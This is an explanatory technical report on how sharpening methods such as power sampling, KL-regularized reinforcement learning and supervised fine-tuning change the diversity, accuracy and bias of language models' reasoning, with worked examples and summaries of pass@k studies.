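# How sharpening a language model's output distribution affects the diversity and bias of its reasoning

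## Reasoning paths, target distributions and how diversity is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When solving a problem, a model usually writes out its working before the answer. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a second attempt at the same problem can follow different reasoning and reach a different answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible solutions to the problem, some right and some wrong.

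Many methods of training and decoding (turning the model's probabilities into text) sharpen this distribution, meaning they move probability from less favoured outputs to more favoured ones. Sharpening often makes the first attempt more likely to be correct, but it can also remove correct alternatives or strengthen an error that already dominated. The effect depends largely on the target distribution, which is the distribution a method would reach if it worked perfectly, and on how far the method falls short of it.

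### From tokens to paths

A reasoning path is one complete text that the model could write in reply to a problem, from the first token to the final answer. Papers also say trajectory, sequence or completion. The software draws the first token from the model's distribution given the problem, appends it, draws the second from the distribution given the problem and the first token, and carries on to the end. The chance of getting exactly this path is the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write as a product:

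p(y₁, …, yₜ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a path is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token become very large differences between paths. A path of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. With 0.98 per token, a path of the same length is about 25,000 times less likely. Short paths have an advantage because their products have fewer factors.

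The path probabilities in this example are far larger than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable. A base model, meaning the model before any sharpening, is given one problem. Three correct paths have probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and all end in answer A. One wrong path has probability 0.30 and ends in answer B. The remaining 0.25 is split among 25 rare wrong paths, at 0.01 each, and each ends in an answer that no other path reaches. The correct mass, the total probability on correct paths, is 0.45, but the most likely single path is the wrong one that ends in B.

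### What counts as different

Suppose the first two correct paths set up the same equation in different words, while the third uses a symmetry argument. The model then has three correct paths, two correct methods (with probabilities 0.35 and 0.10) and one correct answer. If training removed the third path, the model would lose a method but still reach the same answer, whereas removing the second path would only remove one way of wording the first method.

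Token-level diversity, by contrast, describes how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens at one position in the text. A position where "so" and "hence" are about equally likely is diverse in this sense, but the choice between them doesn't affect the mathematics. Elsewhere, a single unlikely token may begin the symmetry argument.

Researchers measure diversity at these levels in different ways. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) reports one minus self-BLEU, where self-BLEU is the average overlap in short word sequences between each response and the others sampled for the same prompt. This score measures wording, so two paraphrases of one argument can score as diverse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) instead assigns probability to strategies. This is closer to what a mathematician would mean by another solution, but someone has to decide which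 texts share a strategy.

### One problem, four targets

The power distribution raises each path's probability to an exponent α above one, then renormalizes so that the results sum to one. It uses only the model's own probabilities. The other three targets in the table need a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer, a proof or a piece of code is correct. One rewards correct paths but applies a penalty, with coefficient β, for moving away from the base model. Another removes incorrect paths and renormalizes the rest. The last gives every correct path the same probability.

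The answer margin in the table is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is high when probability is spread over many paths and zero when one path has all of it.

| | Base model | Power, α = 4 | Reward with penalty, β = 0.5 | Filtered for correctness | Uniform over correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path 1 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
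| Correct path 2 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correct path 3 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.191 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Wrong path, answer B | 0.30 | 0.786 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 rare wrong paths together | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct mass (answer A) | 0.45 | 0.214 | 0.858 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer margin | +0.15 | −0.57 | +0.78 | +1 | +1 |
| Entropy over paths | 2.35 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

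For the power target, the fourth powers of the correct paths' probabilities are 0.0016, 0.00051 and 0.0001, which add up to about 0.0022. The fourth power of 0.30 is 0.0081. After normalization, answer A falls from 0.45 to about 0.21 and B rises to about 0.79, although A began as the more likely answer. All three correct paths lose probability, so this is an example of over-sharpening, which is sharpening that lowers the probability of at least one correct mode. A mode is a path, or a group of similar paths, with a large share of the probability.

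Mild sharpening of this model makes a single attempt slightly more likely to be correct, but it reduces the right answer's lead. Near α = 1.4, the correct mass is 0.49, slightly above its starting value, because the rare wrong paths have shrunk fastest. The margin has fallen from 0.15 to 0.07, and B overtakes A at about α = 1.64.

The power distribution also favours solutions whose probability is concentrated in a few phrasings, because the exponent acts on each path separately. If the wrong solution's 0.30 were spread over ten phrasings at 0.03 each, the same α = 4 would leave answer A with more than 99% of the probability.

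The penalized reward leaves the correct paths with probabilities of 0.381, 0.286 and 0.191, which are still in the ratio 4:3:2. Filtering also keeps that ratio. Only the uniform target raises the probability of the third path relative to the first.

### The optimum of penalized reward

The second target comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training in which the verifier's verdict serves as the reward. Let p be the base model and let r(y) be 1 for a correct path y and 0 for a wrong one. Training looks for a distribution q with a high average reward that stays close to p. The usual gauge of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)], which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective is

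J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)].

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*).

Only the last term depends on q, and its best value is zero, which it reaches when q equals q\*. This optimum is the base probability times exp(reward/β), renormalized. At β = 0.5, the factor for a correct path is e², or 7.39, so the total probability of correct paths is 0.45 × 7.39 / (0.45 × 7.39 + 0.55), about 0.86. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that the same formula gives the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β if the reward is the logarithm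 of the model's own probability instead of a score for correctness.

The coefficient β alone is a poor guide to what the trained model should look like, because the result also depends on the base model's probability of a correct answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that raising this probability to 0.9 requires β = 0.23 when it starts at 0.1 and β = 0.45 when it starts at 0.5. In our problem, β = 0.5 raises it from 0.45 to 0.86, but on a harder problem that starts at 0.05, the same β would raise it to only 0.28.

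As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution, the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. At exactly zero, all always-correct distributions score the same. Dymetman points out that always writing path 1 then scores as well as keeping all three correct paths in their original proportions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already described the extreme case, in which there is a single best sequence and pure reward maximization puts all probability on it. With a very small penalty, the scores differ only slightly. At β = 0.001, the filtered distribution scores 0.9992 and the one-path model 0.9984.

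GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, are more critical of the objective. At the optimum, the ratio of two paths' probabilities is their ratio in the base model times exp(reward difference/β), so at β = 0.01 a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 22,000. When rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the base model however small β is, so a correct path that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. They conclude that collapse follows from the objective itself, and they modify the rewards so that the target distribution is uniform over good solutions.

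With binary rewards, however, the penalized optimum never lowers the total probability of correct paths on any problem, and it never changes their relative proportions. Several studies in later sections report that trained models solve fewer problems than their base models over many attempts. If the verifier is accurate, the penalized optimum cannot explain this. The cause must be either how training approaches that optimum or a penalty set to zero.

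### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), averages over the model's outputs, so it is large when the model produces texts that have almost no probability under the target. Forward KL, KL(target‖model), averages over the target, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to texts that the target contains. The last line of the derivation above has the reverse form, so maximizing penalized reward is the same as minimizing reverse KL to q\*.

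Suppose a target distribution gives two correct methods a probability of 0.495 each and a garbled mixture of the two 0.01. A model that cannot match this target has to settle for one of two approximations. The first puts 0.98 on one method and 0.01 on each of the other outcomes, and the second puts a third on each outcome. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so minimising it selects the model that nearly abandons a method. Forward KL is 1.59 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so minimising it selects the model that keeps both methods but writes garble a third of the time. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms, calling reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, and attributes the narrowness of models after RLVR to reverse KL.

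If the model could match the target exactly, both divergences would reach zero at the same place. The difference between them therefore matters when the model is limited, and Dymetman built an example of this small enough to compute without sampling. There are 27 sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is valid when its first symbol equals its last. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. Its easiest way to produce valid sequences is to repeat the same symbol. With 1/β at 5, the three constant sequences together had 97% of the probability, and with 1/β at 10, a single constant sequence had that much. Entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 as the penalty weakened further, while the filtered target has an entropy of about 2.0. The model in the same restricted family that minimizes forward KL stayed much closer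 to the target, but only 39% of its output was valid, compared with 35% for the base model. Limited capacity does not fully explain the collapse, because gradient ascent still collapsed at large 1/β when the family contained the target.

The slogan does not always hold. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two divergences on a target with an old mode, representing earlier knowledge, and a new mode to learn. Forward KL caused less forgetting when the starting model had one mode, and reverse KL caused less when it had two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the second result by noting that reverse KL can move one of the model's modes toward the new target mode without moving the other. Using forward KL as a penalty also differs from minimizing forward KL to a target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that the optimum under such a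 penalty can still concentrate on one strategy if rewards differ. By its bound, when the best strategy starts with a probability of 30% and the penalty weight β is 0.01, a reward lead of 0.14 is enough to raise that probability to 95%.

Reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite, because any language model gives wrong paths some probability and the target gives them none. Forward KL stays finite, but it requires samples from the target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls intractable to obtain. For the filtered target, we can get them by sampling the base model and keeping the paths the verifier accepts, but this may take many draws. It takes an average of 2.2 draws per accepted path in our example and 10,000 on a problem with a correct mass of 0.0001. The case of theorem proving in Lean covers how well a filtered target works in practice.

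### Metrics and what they miss

The most common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over problems. If an attempt at problem i is correct with probability cᵢ, that problem contributes 1 − (1 − cᵢ)ᵏ to the average. When k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy.

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the correct mass. A model with 0.45 on one correct path and nothing on the other two has the same pass@k, for every k, as our base model, which spreads 0.45 over all three. *LUMOS* (2026) also says that the metric leaves out both the diversity of correct solutions and the distribution of probability across responses. Because pass@1 and pass@k both depend only on the correct mass, they always move in the same direction on a single problem.

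Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions only when averaged over several problems. Suppose training changes the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.95 on one problem and from 0.1 to 0 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.475. Before training, 64 attempts almost always solved both problems, so average pass@64 was about 1.0. Afterwards it is 0.5, because the model can no longer solve the second problem. The two curves cross between k = 2 and k = 3. Researchers usually infer diversity collapse, the loss of alternative paths or answers during training, from this kind of fall at large k. Strictly, the fall shows that the probability of a correct answer has vanished on some problems. It does not detect the loss of alternative solutions to a problem that the model still solves.

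Pass@k at large k has another problem when answers are easy to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used probability questions whose answers take only 30 distinct values, and their base model reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 attempts. Uniform guessing among 30 values would already score 0.89 at 64 attempts. They propose reporting the share of problems on which the correct mass exceeds a threshold. In the two-problem example, the share above 0.8 rises from none to half, while the share above 0.05 falls from all to half, so both the gain and the loss are visible. Guessing is much less of a concern for proofs and programs, which are unlikely to be correct by luck.

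In practice nobody knows the correct mass, and researchers estimate pass@k from n samples of which c are correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the estimator that has become standard. It is one minus the chance that k samples picked from the n, without replacement, are all wrong:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n. They drew 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. With k close to n the estimates become noisy and rankings of models unstable, according to *Don't Pass@k* (2025). Temperature, a decoding setting that flattens or sharpens each choice of token, matters as well. For one of their models Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can flatter either side.

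Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A code model fine-tuned on standalone functions wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of problems when sampled 100 times per problem. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running any tests, solved 44.5% of the problems.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several paths and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no verifier. With enough samples, it returns the most probable answer, which is A for the base model and B for the power target at α = 4. Some papers use a stricter rule that counts a problem as solved only if more than half the samples are correct. The base model fails under this rule because its probability of a correct answer is only 0.45. Voting discards correct answers that are in the minority, and it is useless for proofs, where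 the outputs may all differ.

The answer margin shows whether a vote over many samples will succeed and how safely. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer, and it doesn't measure how many paths or methods lead to that answer. For example, the filtered and uniform targets both have a margin of 1.

Entropy can be computed without an answer key, but it does not distinguish correct paths from wrong ones. The 25 rare wrong paths contribute 1.15 of the base model's total entropy of 2.35. All four targets have lower entropy than the base model, including the two that are always correct, so a fall in entropy does not prove damage. Entropy over final answers also differs from entropy over paths. The filtered target has zero entropy over final answers, even though three distinct solutions remain.

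### Three senses of bias

The wrong path at 0.30 is a bias in the sense of a systematic error in reasoning, perhaps a formula that the model regularly misapplies. It recurs often under repeated sampling, unlike any one of the 25 scattered slips. A verifier can catch it, at least where the answer can be checked.

A social or political slant is a tilt in how a model treats groups of people or contested views. Sharpening can enlarge it even though often no verifier can determine the right output. Suppose a model is asked to choose between two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman, and has one short output for each choice. If it chooses the man 60% of the time, the power distribution with α = 4 raises that to 84%.

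In statistics, an estimator or a training update is biased when its average over many repetitions differs from the quantity it is meant to approximate. For example, estimating pass@k by substituting the observed success rate for c in 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ gives a biased result. With a true correct mass of 0.5, two samples and k = 2, the estimate averages 0.625, while the true value is 0.75. The common RLVR algorithm GRPO scores each sampled path against the average reward of a group sampled for the same problem. Kruszewski and colleagues note that this baseline is biased because the average includes the path's own reward. With a plain average and independent samples, this multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/n, where n is the group size, without changing its direction. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8. This kind of statistical bias is unrelated to prejudice and may be harmless. Other statistical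 biases do affect diversity, including GRPO's tendency to reinforce paths that are already likely, which is discussed in the case on small training batches.

### Why sharpening can help at all

Sharpening can improve a model's accuracy without outside feedback, even though concentrating a distribution adds no information to it. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that the gain is computational. Finding the most likely path is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given path is easy. A model can therefore be better at judging answers than at producing them, and sharpening reduces the computation needed to sample good answers that the model already contains. They use "sharpening" more narrowly than this report does, to mean tilting a model toward outputs that score well on a "self-reward", a measure of the model's own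 certainty such as a path's log-probability.

They construct classes of models for which any algorithm that only samples paths and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of its most likely path. Training can do this sampling once, after which each answer takes a single draw.

They tested the idea on small models of the time by drawing up to 50 responses per prompt and returning the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling in every pairing of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, on every dataset for at least one model. Gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 responses. Fine-tuning on the selected responses, tested on pairings that had already looked promising, transferred some of the benefit. Phi3.5-Mini improved on greedy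 decoding by about 19% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and by under 2% on GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

All of this depends on likely paths tending to be correct. They generally were in the experiments, but accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses grew, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. The condition fails in our example, where the most likely path is wrong. Under the power target with α = 4, that path has more than half the probability, and Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds such a path. Finding the third correct path takes about a hundred draws on average under this target, compared with ten in the base model.

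A different self-reward fixes the problem in this example. It scores each path by the total probability of all paths that share its final answer, which majority voting estimates. A then scores higher, 0.45 to 0.30. In the experiments, voting also generally brought larger gains than picking the most likely path.

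## Reinforcement learning on mathematics, compared with the base model over many attempts

RLVR usually raises the share of mathematics problems that a model solves in one attempt. It is harder to tell whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, because one attempt cannot distinguish a problem that the base model never solves from one that it solves once in a hundred tries. Since 2025, several groups have given trained models and their base models hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. In most of these comparisons, with enough attempts, the base model solves as many problems as the trained model, and often slightly more.

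### Where the curves cross

Much of this work responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They took open models (whose weights anyone can download) that other groups had trained with GRPO, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and compared them with their base models, sampling up to 1,024 solutions per problem. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with images showed a similar pattern.

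On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and measured it at several points. The figures are percentages.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
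|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1. By step 150, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model at step 150 was ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7 on the new problems at k = 256, compared with 69.1 for the base model. The number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the trained model therefore depends on how long training runs, and it can exceed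 256.

These runs had no KL penalty, so the objective did not favour keeping rare correct solutions. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower. The exact optimum under such a penalty never reduces the total probability of correct solutions, so the likely cause is the training process, in particular small batches, which the next case covers. Low entropy at the end of training explains only part of the base model's lead, since raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap.

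### Were the trained model's solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models. As part of their evidence, they sampled 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME24 problems, and computed the perplexity of each solution under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model gives most of the tokens a high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, which means they resembled text that the base model tends to write.

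Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is a weak test of whether the base model would produce a given solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive choice to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That choice makes the solution 10,000 times less likely but raises its overall perplexity by less than 1%.

A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on the solutions of a stronger model, solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues plotted. A model of this size can therefore solve more problems than its base version does, so the limit seen with reinforcement learning comes from the training method.

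### Problems gained and lost

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average such as pass@k. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted both. They first prove that training a model on its own samples cannot lead it to a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. The theorem alone rules out no solution, because a language model gives every text some positive probability. They therefore use a practical threshold, and count a question as within reach if at least one of several thousand responses passes the verifier. If all 8,192 attempts at a question fail, the model's chance of answering it correctly on any one attempt is below about 0.0004, with 95% confidence.

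The table gives their totals across mathematics, science, programming and other questions. A question is "lost" if only the base model solved it and "gained" if only the trained model did. Where the table gives two numbers of attempts, the larger is for mathematics.

| Trained model | Attempts per question | Solved by both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 8,192 or 2,048 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 |
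| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 or 2,048 | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 or 2,048 | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 or 1,024 | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 or 1,024 | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 256 | 761 | 104 | 83 |
| OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 8,192 | 781 | 4 | 3 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may go unsolved in a second batch from the same model. Chance should produce similar numbers of losses and gains. By a simple sign test, it could explain the surplus of losses for the Phi-4, OLMo-2 and image models, but is unlikely to explain it for the other four. The losses are also proportionally small. ProRL-1.5B lost about 6% of the questions that its base model could solve, and the two 14-billion-parameter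 models lost about 1%.

Wu and colleagues also measured entropy, using 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks. Entropy over final answers fell in every trained model, while entropy per token fell in some and rose in others. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The two can move in opposite directions because token entropy averages the uncertainty at each position in the text, whereas answer entropy depends only on the final answers. A model can vary its wording, the order of its steps and its checks at hundreds of positions and still reach the same answer.

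Wu and colleagues suggest that token entropy may have risen because longer responses contain more decision points. That fits DAPO-32B, whose responses more than tripled in length, but not ProRL-1.5B, whose token entropy also rose even though its responses became more than a third shorter. A fall in answer entropy doesn't by itself show harm, since answer entropy also falls when a model becomes more reliably correct.

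### The same loss in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, can have the same effect without reinforcement learning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over about 30,000 solved problems. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning, until the model put most of its probability on a single reasoning path for each problem.

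Their explanation uses the model's error rate on each problem, which is one minus the probability of a correct answer. For two attempts, average pass@2 is exactly one minus the square of the mean error rate minus the variance of the error rate across problems. For more attempts they prove an upper bound with the same ingredients:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean error)² + variance of error]^(k/2)

Fine-tuning lowers the model's mean error but makes it more likely to either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on a given problem. In the previous section's two-problem example, the mean error falls from 0.70 to 0.525, while the variance across problems rises from 0.04 to 0.23.

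Dang and colleagues also reported in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) that reinforcement learning after this kind of fine-tuning did not restore the lost pass@k. They proved a matching result for a simplified setting with several equally good actions and one bad one, where training without a KL penalty ends with all probability on one of the good actions. Adding the penalty keeps the good actions in their original proportions, as in the optimum derived earlier.

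Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint (copies of the model saved during training) recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and gave a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint. Raising the temperature improved results over many attempts but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. The collapse was milder in a larger model. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of reasoning problems, pass@k kept rising, but the increase slowed.

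Outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning may reduce the diversity of a model's output far more than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity on creative writing. The base model scored 0.540, and two versions with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.276 and 0.240. Applying reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model gave a score of 0.543.

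### Where in a solution the alternatives disappear

In ordinary mathematics nobody can list every valid solution, so researchers cannot tell from samples what share of them a model has lost. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid expression, treating reorderings such as 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same. Coverage is the share of these solutions that appear at least once in 320 samples.

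They followed two training runs, one of Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and one of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO.

| Run and checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

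The PPO run first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The 67% fall is measured from step 50, and the final model still had slightly higher coverage than the base model. The comparison with the base model is unreliable, though, because fewer than 3% of its outputs had the required format. The later fall is clearer, since coverage dropped from 0.564 to 0.286 on 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps. The model was therefore losing solutions even to problems it still solved, and pass@k does not show this loss.

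Zhou and Li then asked whether the model no longer started certain solutions or could no longer finish them. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through one opening is the chance of choosing it times the chance of finishing correctly from there. To see which factor had changed, they took valid solutions from the enumerating program and measured how likely the model was to produce each token early and late in the PPO run. Up to the first operation, log-probability fell by 4.50 per token, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. In the rest of the solution, it fell by only 0.28 per token.

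Zhou and Li also gave the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it finish the solution. At step 275, the model produced a solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of samples on its own and in 21.2% when given the opening. At step 50, it did so in 11.3% of samples when given the opening, so training had made it better at finishing solutions that it now rarely began on its own. The most direct evidence comes from 28 openings that had led to solutions at step 50 but never did in 320 samples without a supplied opening at step 275. When given these openings, the step-275 model finished correctly 53% of the time.

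This result is easy to get on Countdown, because only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. Longer problems leave more room for error, but when Zhou and Li gave trained models a first calculation that the base model had used and the trained model had dropped, the trained models still completed 85% of solutions on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and 71% on MATH500. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's total. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, it never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and 53 of its solutions set up the same forward equation.

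If the problem is missing openings, a repair should restore them. Asking the late model for a different method barely changed coverage. Mixing weights from step 50 into layers 20 to 28 raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 with no loss of accuracy, which agrees with Dang and colleagues' result for fine-tuning. Taking half of the samples from the step-50 model raised coverage to 0.211 but lowered pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.161. The last two repairs require a saved copy of the early checkpoint.

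Fine-tuning can also be a remedy if the data are varied enough. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown and reached a coverage of 0.471 with one solution per puzzle in the training data and 0.766 with eight. Imitation therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse that Dang and colleagues observed.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Verifiers for mathematics normally check only the final answer, so pass@k also counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that these answers explain why base models catch up. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt with both a correct answer and correct reasoning (the "chain of thought"). An 8-billion-parameter model judges the reasoning,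 and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

They also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and unsound reasoning with probability 0.1, and that 20% of a model's paths are sound. The average reward is then 0.26. GRPO compares each path's reward with this average. On average, sound paths score 0.64 above it and unsound paths 0.16 below, so the update tends to shift probability toward sound reasoning. The argument holds whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. But it treats all sound paths as one group, so a model could still lose one sound method while becoming more reliable with another.

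The evidence on lucky guesses is mixed. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were five of six and four of six. These small samples suggest that many of the base model's rare successes come from sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that base models caught up with trained models in programming, where luck matters much less. Wen and colleagues' measure covers far more solutions, but it will understate what a base model can do if the judge tends to reject the model's terse or untidy working.

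Another possible artefact is that trained models run out of space or write answers that the verifier cannot read. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests for this with DeepScaleR-1.5B on 1,060 new competition problems. On 33 of these problems, the base model had succeeded at least once but the trained model failed in all 128 attempts. Of those 4,224 failed outputs, 99.1% ended normally with a properly marked answer, so truncation and formatting cannot explain the failures. Chance could still explain some of them, because even an unchanged model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem will fail all 128 new attempts 37% of the time.

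### Longer and broader training

Another reply is that the early experiments were too narrow and too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in May 2025 that base models may already have had so much training on mathematics that little was left to gain there, and that many runs ended before the model had explored much. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. It used a KL penalty to limit how far the model moved from a reference model, which was reset periodically. They reported large gains over many attempts on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which the base model struggled.

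Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL-1.5B again and found that answer format explained part of the gap between it and the base model. ProRL-1.5B had been trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned which formats its checker accepted, while the base model often wrote fractions or spacing that the checker rejected. With clearer instructions and more tolerant checking, the base model solved every problem in several tasks when given enough attempts. On a dice task, it solved 0% of problems in one attempt and 100% in 8,192, while ProRL-1.5B reached 100% within 32.

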